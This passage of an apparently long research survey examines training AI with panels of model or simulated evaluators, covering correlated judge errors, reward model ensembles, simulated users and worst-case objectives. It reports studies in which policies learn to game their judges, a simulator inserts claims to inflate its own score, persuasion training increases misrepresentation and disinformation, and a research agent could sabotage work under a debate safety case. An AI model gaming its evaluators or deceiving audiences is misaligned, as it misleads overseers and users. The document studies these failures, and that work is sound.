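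Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Newer models fit this pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. On the benchmark RewardBench, the models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The errors of five small open models had a correlation of only 0.20, but their average accuracy was 66%.

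High correlation doesn't make the stronger judges a worse choice. If two judges each err with probability p, both err with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

By this formula, two of the frontier judges are both wrong on about 5% of items, and two of the open judges on 16%. The frontier judges lost this advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful and harmless answers, where their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. The formula gives 21% for them on that dataset and 19% for the open models. Stronger judges therefore share fewer errors in total only on tasks where they are much more accurate.

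Mixing strong and weak judges had similarly uneven results. On RewardBench, adding the five open models to six frontier ones doubled the effective panel size from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

Some of these shared errors may be errors in the benchmark. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models repeated another judge's confident error in 82 of 83 cases. When that many models disagree with a label, the label may be wrong or the question ambiguous. But benchmark errors probably don't explain all the shared mistakes. On the items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, about half of the mistakes involved seeing a contradiction where the human annotators saw none, which looks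 more like a habit the models share.

### Reward model ensembles

The first panels of automated evaluators were made up of reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement, both to label the training data and later to check the policies. The researchers tried combining the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

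Picking the best-scoring of up to 12,500 answers reduced true quality when a single reward model scored them. Using the lowest score from several reward models, or penalizing disagreement among them, prevented this decline. In reinforcement learning, both rules reduced the decline, and they prevented it when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* They compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in the final stage of training with ensembles whose members had also gone through separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They used each kind to choose among summaries, then had a larger reward model compare the chosen summaries with the original policy's. It rated the chosen summary higher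 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the first kind of ensemble and 90% with the second. Diversity helped, but it didn't stop reward hacking. In the human data for a chatbot, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training, the share rose to roughly 50% in chatbots trained with three of the five individual reward models, and in the one trained with the whole ensemble.

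The ensemble failed because its reward models disagreed mainly on borderline answers like those in their training data. Reinforcement learning moved the policy towards unfamiliar answers, where the models all made the same mistake. When all five scores are inflated by similar amounts, neither penalising disagreement nor taking the lowest score corrects the error. For the same reason, a low error correlation measured before training may not last.

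*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later work that reduced the computation that ensembles need, for instance by having several scoring heads share one model. This sharing also gives the ensemble's members more in common.

### Exploits that work on several judges

Judges from different model families show similar weaknesses when policies are trained against them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics against eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, none of which had the correct answers. In all 11 policy-judge pairings where Wang measured acceptance, the judge accepted more of the policy's answers after training, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. One accepted answer was right until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Late in training, the strongest judge accepted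 about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted 76–99%.

Each of these policies trained against its own judge, so the results don't show that another judge would accept the same wrong answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a blind spot common to judges of different model families and sizes. In its main experiment, the judge accepted 72% of answers before training and 94% after, while the proportion that were correct stayed at about 20%.

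Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of transfer in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate a large one, gpt-oss-120b, then trained policies against the small judges and used the large one to evaluate the policies. When the small judges scored without reasoning, the policies learned to exploit them, and the large judge's scores eventually fell. The large judge's scores kept rising for policies trained against small judges that reasoned before scoring.

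A held-out evaluator confirmed the improvement, which is the usual test of success, but when Liu and colleagues read one policy's outputs, they found that it had learned an exploit that worked on both judges. The exploit also worked on a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as the judge, with different prompts and with comparisons instead of scores. The policy had only 8 billion parameters, but it beat the benchmark's reference model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to guard against the exploit didn't stop it.

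The transfer was weaker on the benchmark's harder prompts, where the same policy scored only 39%, and for policies built from two other models. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another company might have given lower scores. Still, the experiment shows that a high score from a held-out judge is weak evidence of quality if that judge may share the training judge's flaws.

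### Audiences that reward misrepresentation

Evaluators can also share a flaw because they all lack the same information. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 personas in the audience. For each product, candidate or news story, the audience chose between two messages, and training reinforced the majority's choice. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked messages from before and after training for several kinds of harm.

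The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The table gives matched results for the version with comments.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Type of harm | Messages with harm before training | Messages with harm after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
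| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The harms were mostly rare, but they became more common in five of these six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Disinformation nearly tripled in the social media posts of the Qwen model, which also had the largest gain in win rate. Disinformation fell in the Llama model's posts.

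The personas saw only the messages, not the facts behind them. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. None of the 20 personas could have known this, and adding thousands more built from different models would not have helped, but a single evaluator with the product description could have caught the error.

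### Flaws that people share

Real people might have done no better in that position. When El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, so the gains carried over from simulated customers to people. But GPT-4o found misrepresentation in fewer than 3% of that model's pitches, so most of the preference must have come from other changes in the writing, and the result doesn't show that people reward false claims in particular.

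People seem to make more varied errors than models. By Kohli's measure, human panels had an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the nine models. But Kohli treated the majority view of 100 annotators as the correct answer, so a mistake most people make would count as correct.

Training can also magnify a mild human preference. In the summarisation data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. After training against the ensemble, the policy's summaries were about twice as long. Other shared weaknesses are more serious. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that training on human feedback can make people accept wrong answers more often.

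Checking a policy with real people can reveal that it exploits flaws only models have. One such flaw may be agreeableness. *PRISM-X* (2026) scored users from 1 to 10 on how readily they agreed with and praised a chatbot's messages, and real users averaged 1.18 while simulated ones averaged 3.41. But if people share a flaw with the models, a larger or more representative sample of people won't reveal the exploit. The developer needs evaluators who know something that ordinary users don't, such as the right answer or the product's specifications. El and Zou's test could include such evaluators by showing half of the participants the original product description. If those participants liked the trained model's pitches less than the others did, the difference would show how much of the pitches' appeal depended on customers not knowing the facts.

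## Do simulated panels represent the people they stand for?

Simulated evaluators and real people may both fall for a trick, but at very different rates. In the earlier example, where an honest answer earns 0.70, suppose that 60% of simulated evaluators fall for it but only 10% of people do. The trick then earns 0.76 in training but only 0.46 with people, so the policy learns it even if the developer keeps redrawing the simulated evaluators.

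A simulated panel can fail to represent the intended population in two ways. It may be modeled on the wrong people, such as whoever signed up to rate answers, or it may be modeled on the right people but not behave like them. Better selection solves only the first problem, because quotas for age, sex and education don't fix a flaw in the model that plays all the personas.

### Choosing whom to represent

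Citizens' assemblies choose their members by sortition, a lottery among volunteers with quotas that make the assembly resemble the public. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies sortition to human raters in a method called DemPO. The study used 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters in PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographics and their preferences between chatbot answers. Its target population was US adults.

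The quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the population, so a group that makes up 20% of US adults had to fill between 18% and 22% of the seats. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 members. The quotas apply to one attribute at a time, so a panel required to be half women and half over-fifties could meet both quotas with only younger women and older men.

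Many different panels can satisfy the same quotas, so the method also needs a fair way to choose among them. It uses a rule called LEXIMIN, which picks the lottery over acceptable panels that makes the lowest individual chance of serving as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. For example, if a pool has eight graduates and two non-graduates, and a panel of four needs two of each, both non-graduates have to serve. LEXIMIN gives each graduate a 25% chance, whereas a careless rule might pick the same two graduates every time.

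Sana and colleagues then trained models in two ways. Hard Panel draws one panel S of k raters and discards everyone else's data. If L_i is the average training loss on rater i's comparisons, Hard Panel minimises

(1/k) Σ L_i, summed over the members of S.

Soft Panel keeps all the raters and weights each one by π_i, the probability that the lottery selects them:

(1/k) Σ π_i L_i, summed over the whole pool.

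Rater i appears in the first sum with probability π_i, so the second sum is the average of the first over all the panels the lottery could draw. Hard Panel uses one fixed panel, while Soft Panel optimizes what the developer would optimize on average by drawing new panels throughout training.

To test the methods, Sana and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They compared these with models trained on either the whole pool or 230 raters marked in PRISM as a representative US sample. They judged the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

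At 8 billion parameters, the Hard Panel model ranked above the whole-pool model 61.8% of the time and above the US-sample model 57.6% of the time. The Soft Panel model ranked above the whole-pool model only 52.0% of the time. The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes.

Hard Panel's large lead is puzzling, because both methods have the same objective on average. The difference may come from something other than demographic balance. Every model received the same number of updates, so the Hard Panel run went through its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the whole-pool run went through its data twice. Shortening the Hard Panel run narrowed its lead only slightly, which suggests the size of the updates was not the main cause. But Sana and colleagues drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky one, and their comparison did not include a model trained on 145 raters chosen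 without quotas. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, so the panel matched the country's demographics without being a sample of its residents.

The effect was small between Soft Panel and the whole pool, which is a cleaner test because both used all the comparisons. The quotas may not explain all of that effect, since Soft Panel also stopped raters who had made many comparisons from counting for more.

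The test also relied on GPT-5.2 to apply the public's principles as the public would. Several studies from 2026 compared simulated users with real ones to test whether a model can stand in for people in this way.

### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

The largest of these comparisons is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It uses the 165 retail and air-travel customer-service tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In place of the usual simulated customer, 451 crowd workers talked to an agent built on GPT-5.2 and then rated it, with three conversations for each task. The researchers also ran the same tasks and agent with 31 simulators.

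They summarised the match in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, which averages six scores. Four of them compare behaviour: style, how much information users give at once, how they handle clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each of these averages several measurements. If a measurement is M for the simulator and H for people, it scores

200 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real users on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that simulated and real users give the agent.

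Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Simulated users were generally easier for the agent to deal with than real ones, because they gave more details at once and made fewer accusations. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of real users' messages. The agent's success rate reached 77.8% with simulators, compared with 63.6% with real users.

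The simulators also rated the conversation too favorably. GPT-5.1 overestimated people's ratings of how human-like the agent was by 55% of the rating scale, although it slightly underestimated their ratings of whether the agent had completed the task. Training a policy on such ratings would do little to make it sound less robotic.

Basing the reward on the final state of the database would avoid these biases, but Zhou and colleagues found that the results of this check often differed from users' judgments too. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check may not be at fault, since people can be wrong about whether a booking went through, but a reward based on the database measures something different from satisfaction.

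Telling the simulator how people behave is not a reliable fix. When the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect their findings and tested it on 50 tasks, some behaviours became more realistic, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Training a model specifically for the role has worked better, at least for some behaviours. In *ODYSSIM*, much the same group (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter simulator, OSim-8B, on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets and then on simulation tasks. It scored 93.2 for reactions, almost the same as the 93.5 found when comparing groups of people with each other. Its overall index was 75.4, about level with DeepSeek-V3.1.

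However, the agent's success rate with OSim-8B differed from its rate with people by an average of 25.5 percentage points across levels of difficulty, compared with 11.9 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 8.1 points between groups of people. This matters for training because the policy learns from which actions succeed. A simulator whose complaints sound realistic can still reward the wrong strategy, and an index that averages scores for realistic language and realistic outcomes can hide this.

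Training a simulator can also teach it to game its judge, which is the problem the simulator is meant to help solve. *ODYSSIM* reports that a simulator trained on social conversations scored by an LLM judge began inserting claims into the dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect. About 20–25% of its outputs contained such attempts to influence the judge, until a detector and a penalty brought the rate close to zero. On other tasks, where the judge deducted points for errors, the simulator learned to say little more than "I'm fine", which gave the judge no errors to penalize.

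### Whom the simulation fits worst

A simulator can match average behaviour and still be a poor substitute for a particular group. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared how often an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded at τ-bench's retail tasks when the customer was a person and when GPT-4o played the customer. The human participants were from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with the US participants divided into White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people, each of whom did four tasks from a set of 18.

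| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated users, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

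The difference between the two US dialect groups remained statistically significant after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences in success between countries were not significant.

The last column averages the size of the gap over six levels of difficulty, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. For US participants as a whole, the average gap was 15.1 points, although the overall success rates were much closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% with simulated users. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users.

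Some of this gap probably arises because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, which makes the task look impossible. This doesn't explain the difference between dialect groups, because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated results.

The study used one generic simulated customer with no stated identity, so it doesn't test whether a persona would have represented AAVE speakers better. But it does show why a demographic label is not enough. If a panel contains the right share of simulated AAVE speakers but they all talk like the generic customer, training won't include the conversations in which the policy fails.

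Copying a specific individual's judgements is harder still. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and chose the first, the second or neither. The researchers gave a language model up to eight of an annotator's past judgements, sometimes with the annotator's spoken reasons, and asked it to predict new ones. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

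In the best overall setting, which used eight examples with reasons, the model correctly predicted the annotator's choice 58.1% of the time on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness. Without examples, it scored 48.2% and 50.0%. However, the method did not significantly outperform always guessing the annotator's most frequent choice. He and colleagues didn't ask the annotators to judge the same pairs again, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the annotators' own inconsistency.

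The method captured some of the differences between individual annotators. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the method correctly predicted their choice about 36% of the time, whereas predicting the majority view would always have been wrong. But annotators who often disagreed with the others were harder to predict overall.

Mistakes about individuals needn't matter for the average objective if the panel as a whole has the right mix of views. It would matter more if the simulation consistently shifted people towards the majority view. Suppose 20% of people dislike an answer that everyone else likes, and the simulation moves half of them to the majority view. Average approval rises only from 80% to 90%, but the panel has half as many dissenters as it should, so a developer looking for the least satisfied people would have fewer chances to find them.

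### What changes for real users

Fidelity scores don't measure how the trained policy treats people, which is what matters in the end. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the simulator. Each run started from the same 3-billion-parameter assistant and used the same two LLM judges to supply the reward. One simulator was an ordinary chatbot prompted to play a user. Another was the same chatbot fine-tuned on the user's side of about 270,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models.

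In the final test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, for at least five turns, and chose the better response at each turn.

| Assistant | Judges' score with role-playing simulator | Judges' score with human-data simulator | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | n/a |
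| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with human-data simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one. In a direct comparison, they preferred the assistant trained with the human-data simulator 57.3% of the time. The judges were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the simulated users.

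The role-playing assistant also gained 12 points with the human-data simulator, which wasn't used in its training. A developer who tested it only with this second, more realistic simulator would still have expected an improvement that people didn't see.

Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-playing simulator, and tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. With the basic simulator, the trained assistant beat the original 55.4% of the time. Starting each conversation with a real user's message raised this win rate to 59.9%, and adding varied personas raised it to 61.3%. With the human-data simulator, it was 68.4%. A larger simulator helped only when trained on human data, in which case going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. The advantage of human data was greatest in open-ended work such as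 creative writing and was not significant in mathematics or coding, where the user's reactions matter less.

These results seem to conflict with the User-Sim Index, where UserLM-8B, an earlier simulator that also learned from WildChat users, scored 62.0, well below several prompted chatbots. This is probably because the index uses customer-service tasks, which require the simulator to follow detailed instructions about what to buy or cancel. Zhou and colleagues think UserLM-8B and similar models do this poorly. WildChat contains open-ended requests, like those in the writing study. Human data seems to help most when it comes from the kind of conversation the policy will have.

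### When the policy leaves the simulator's data behind

A simulator that matches people well at the start of training may not do so by the end. The human-data simulator learned from people's replies to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but training may change the assistant's answers until they are unlike anything in those conversations, which is a form of distribution shift. Suh and colleagues warn that the simulator may then respond unrealistically, and that the assistant can learn to exploit those responses.

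Errors of this kind build up over a conversation, because each unrealistic reply becomes part of the input for the next. If each simulated reply has a 5% chance of being one that no real user would give, a five-turn conversation stays realistic 77% of the time. If changes in the policy raise that chance to 20%, the figure falls to 33%.

Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations from the middle of real ones and continuing them for only a turn or two. With two simulated replies instead of five, the 33% in this example becomes 64%. But a policy trained on only the next two turns may never learn to ask questions that help later in the conversation. Another option is to collect new conversations between people and the updated assistant and retrain the simulator on them, but this brings back some of the cost that simulation avoided. The researchers didn't measure how quickly their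 simulator became less realistic or test either remedy.

### Human judgement in a safety case

Distribution shift is more serious when the simulated person is the judge and the policy may be more capable than the people it learns from. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer and a judge picks the winner, with the aim that honest arguments win.

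Since people can't judge every debate, the argument relies on simulated human judgement, and it needs a limit on two kinds of systematic error. People's own judgements must not be too far from the truth in any consistent way, and the simulation must not be too far from people's judgements. To see why both limits matter, let v(y) be the true value of an answer y, h(y) people's average verdict and s(y) the simulated verdict. Then

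|s(y) − v(y)| ≤ |s(y) − h(y)| + |h(y) − v(y)|.

If each error on the right is at most 0.05, the simulated verdict is within 0.10 of the truth, so it ranks two answers correctly whenever their true values differ by more than 0.20. In the example at the start of this section, the simulation error on the trick is 0.30, more than enough to rank the trick above the honest answer.

Today's simulated users have errors well above 0.05. Of the 16 simulators in Zhou and colleagues' main table, even the one whose ratings were closest to people's was off by about 22% of the scale on average. Averaging more judgements would reduce random error, but not GPT-5.1's consistent tendency to find the agent human-like. Those ratings concern customer service, and a simulated judge of research debates might do better or worse.

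The limits also have to hold for the answers that training favours, and a test on ordinary answers may include very few of them. If one answer in 100 uses the trick before training, an error of 0.30 on that answer changes the panel's average score by only 0.003. The simulation would look accurate in the test, and training would then make the trick common.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, raised a related objection to the sketch, that training may push the simulated humans out of distribution. A debater rewarded for persuading a simulated judge has an incentive to find arguments unlike those the judge learned from, and a limit on error that held for familiar arguments might not hold for these.

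The reply to this objection was that the sketch already has the agent continue training during deployment, so the developer doesn't have to rely on one set of judgements collected at the start. This answers the objection only if the simulated judge also keeps learning, from fresh human verdicts on the new arguments. If only the debaters continue to train, they have more time to find the judge's errors.

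The fresh verdicts also have to keep pace with training. Lambert's textbook describes human ratings arriving in weekly batches, while a policy changes at every training step. A developer could slow or pause training until people had judged a sample of the latest debates. That would keep the simulation close to human judgement, but if a new kind of argument misleads people too, the simulated judge will learn from their verdicts to accept it.

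## Is it better to train against evaluators chosen to find fault?

When a panel of evaluators matches the public, a group that makes up 2% of the public has only 2% of the influence, so a policy can serve that group badly and lose almost no reward. Worst-case training instead uses the scores of whichever evaluators are currently least satisfied. It can also stop a policy from learning a trick that most evaluators fall for, as long as some don't.

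In the running example, where 60% of evaluators have the flaw, the trick averages 0.76 under fresh sampling and beats the honest answer's 0.7. Under the worst-case objective, the trick scores 0.4, the approval it gets from evaluators without the flaw, so the honest answer scores higher. This would be true even if 99% of evaluators had the flaw, provided the developer could find one of the other 1%. Neither objective helps if all evaluators have the flaw.

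If a policy recognises flawed evaluators and uses the trick only on them, its lowest score is 0.7, the same as the honest policy's. Worst-case training therefore removes the incentive to target gullible people but doesn't penalise a policy that already does so. People a policy has manipulated give it high scores, so a search for dissatisfied evaluators won't find them.

### Finding the least satisfied

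A developer needs several verdicts from the same evaluator, or from a group of similar evaluators, to learn who is dissatisfied. If the developer instead draws five new evaluators for each answer and rewards the policy only when all five approve, the honest answer passes 17% of the time (0.7⁵) and the trick passes 25% of the time (0.76⁵). When the draws are independent, the chance of unanimous approval depends only on average approval, so the trick still earns more reward.

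Most worst-case methods use groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model to minimise

max E[loss | g], taken over the groups g,

which is the average loss in the group where the model does worst. This also protects against any change in the groups' sizes, because the average loss over a mixture of groups can't exceed the loss in the worst one.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on classification tasks where a misleading shortcut usually works. In one, most waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could identify them from the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Another task was to recognise hair colour, with few examples of blond men. The third was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never"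 are an unreliable clue.

| Task | Ordinary training: average accuracy | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: average accuracy | Group DRO, stopped early: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Contradiction | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy fell by one to four percentage points, while accuracy in the worst group rose by 12 to 47. But these gains depended on stopping training early. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to the end, the models classified nearly every training example correctly in every group, so the worst-case objective had almost no error left to reduce. On new photographs, accuracy for the worst hair-colour group was then 41.1%, no better than with ordinary training. Similarly, if a few simulated people represent a small group of evaluators, a policy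 could learn to please them without serving the rest of the group.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied the worst-case idea to chatbots. The method sorts users into groups by their choices between answers. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the chatbot. At each step, it finds the group whose reward model gives the chatbot's answers the lowest average score and updates the chatbot to raise that score. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the original model.

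In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a policy trained with a single reward model beat the original chatbot 54–56% of the time by the larger group's standards, but only 45–46% by the smaller group's. MaxMin-RLHF raised the smaller group's figure to 56–60% without lowering the larger group's.

That comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because the method seems to have learned its reward models from equal numbers of users in each group. A single reward model trained on equal numbers scored 52–54% with the second group, so the gain from the worst-case objective itself was between two and eight points. The test had only 50 prompts, so each prompt accounts for two points.

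The larger group doesn't have to lose anything if one answer can please both groups. In a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. But preferences conflict in the earlier example, where users want either brief or detailed answers. A policy that can't tell these users apart does best on average by always being brief, which leaves the minority who want detail at 0.5. Under the worst-case objective, the policy chooses at random between brief and detailed answers. Both groups then average 0.7, so the majority loses 0.2 and the overall average falls by 0.04.

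How the developer draws the groups also determines whether the method protects against exploits. If 60% of every group has the flaw, the trick averages 0.76 in each, so training on the worst group's score still rewards it. Groups based on age or region would fail in this way if the flaw were unrelated to either. Grouping people by their past choices might work better, but only if those choices included answers that exposed the flaw.

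### When one evaluator sets the standard

Suppose the allowed set includes an evaluator who approves only refusals, and everyone else approves a refusal with probability 0.1. The honest answer and the trick now both have a worst score of 0, while a refusal has a worst score of 0.1. If the policy must always give the same kind of answer, refusing is best. If it can vary its answers, the best policy is to refuse about 44% of the time and answer honestly otherwise, which gets a score of 0.44 from everyone. Including one unusual evaluator has therefore lowered the approval of all the others from 0.7 to 0.44.

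An evaluator doesn't need extreme views to have this effect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that if one group's labels contain many errors, group DRO either fits those errors or leaves that group with a higher loss than the others. Training would similarly focus on an evaluator whose verdicts are close to random, even though this can't improve anything. Malicious raters can exploit the same weakness.

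A less extreme objective is the average score among the least satisfied fraction α of evaluators, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). With α = 0.2, the developer averages the scores of the least satisfied 20%. When α is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0, it becomes the worst case.

In the example with 60% flawed evaluators, the trick scores 0.4 for any α up to 0.4, because the average includes only evaluators without the flaw. Above that, the average also includes flawed evaluators, and the trick's score rises until it equals honesty's at α = 0.8. In general, honesty scores higher if α is less than twice the share of evaluators without the flaw. An α of 0.2 therefore protects against the trick until 90% of the population has the flaw.

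The same α limits the influence of the evaluator who wants refusals. If such evaluators make up 1% of the population, they make up 5% of the least satisfied 20%. The honest answer then scores 0.665 and constant refusal 0.1. Refusal scores higher only when these evaluators form more than about 38% of the least satisfied group, which would require an α below 0.027. This protection requires extra scoring, because the developer has to collect scores from about five times as many evaluators as it trains on to find the least satisfied fifth.

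*DARC* (2026) uses a smoother version of this idea to choose among answers that a model has already written. It treats disagreement among raters as a risk, and ranks answers by

−(1/β) ln E[exp(−βR)],

where R is a rater's satisfaction and a larger β gives unhappy raters more weight. With 60% flawed evaluators, taking R as each evaluator's chance of approving, the trick scores 0.72 at β = 1, just above honesty, but 0.57 at β = 5. On several benchmarks, *DARC* reduced disagreement and improved the worst results while average quality remained competitive.

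Choosing α or β is still a matter of judgement. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model whose caution the user can adjust later, but it offers no rule for setting α in a given application. Its α also refers to the worst of the model's responses, not to the least satisfied evaluators, so a model can avoid its worst responses and still consistently disappoint the same group of people.

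### Difficult but plausible partners

Another way to avoid extreme evaluators is to restrict who can be chosen. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Overcooked, a video game in which two players make soup in a shared kitchen. The policy has to cooperate with strangers, so its training partners have much the same role as simulated users do for a chatbot.

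An adversary rewarded for lowering the team's score will learn to sabotage the cooking, so the policy learns little about working with people who want to help. The researchers' method, GOAT, prevents this by separating the partner from the adversary. The researchers first train a generative model on 100,000 games between cooperative simulated players, then freeze it. The model turns a list of 16 numbers into a partner with a particular style of play. The adversary can choose the numbers but can't change the model, so it can only select partners from the range of cooperative play the model has learned.

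This still leaves incompetent partners. When the adversary simply minimised the team's score, it kept choosing from one region of poor players, including a partner that stood still in a corner. GOAT instead has the adversary maximise regret,

V(partner, partner) − V(partner, policy),

where V is the score of a pair. The first term is what the partner achieves with a copy of itself. A partner that never moves scores nothing with its copy, so it offers no regret and the adversary has no reason to choose it. A partner that does well with its copy but badly with the policy reveals something the policy could learn. As the policy improves with one style of partner, the regret there shrinks and the adversary moves to another.

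Forty people then each played six rounds, every round with a different AI partner. On the harder of two kitchen layouts, where players could make two kinds of soup, GOAT scored 38% higher than GAMMA, the previous best method. GAMMA draws partners at random from a generative model of the same kind, so this is close to a direct comparison between random and adversarial selection. On the other layout, the two methods' scores did not differ significantly. Chaudhary and colleagues think both methods were already near the best possible score there, in which case training with difficult partners could add little.

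The result supports choosing difficult partners from a plausible range, but an Overcooked partner can't be fooled into awarding points, because the game awards them by counting soups. Choosing evaluators by regret could backfire when evaluators make mistakes. In the running example, a flawed evaluator gives the trick 1 and the honest answer only 0.7, so the honest answer has a regret of 0.3. An evaluator without the flaw prefers the honest answer, which then has no regret. An adversary that maximised regret would choose the flawed evaluators and push the policy towards the trick. To avoid this, the developer would have to measure regret against the best acceptable answer, which requires some way of recognising one.

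The limit on plausibility also depends on the generative model. Chaudhary and colleagues note that their method needs enough data for the model to learn the range of behaviour rather than a few examples. If a user simulator has gaps, a search for the most difficult simulated user may find the one it simulates least accurately. Random sampling would select that user only occasionally, but an adversary would select it repeatedly.

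### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

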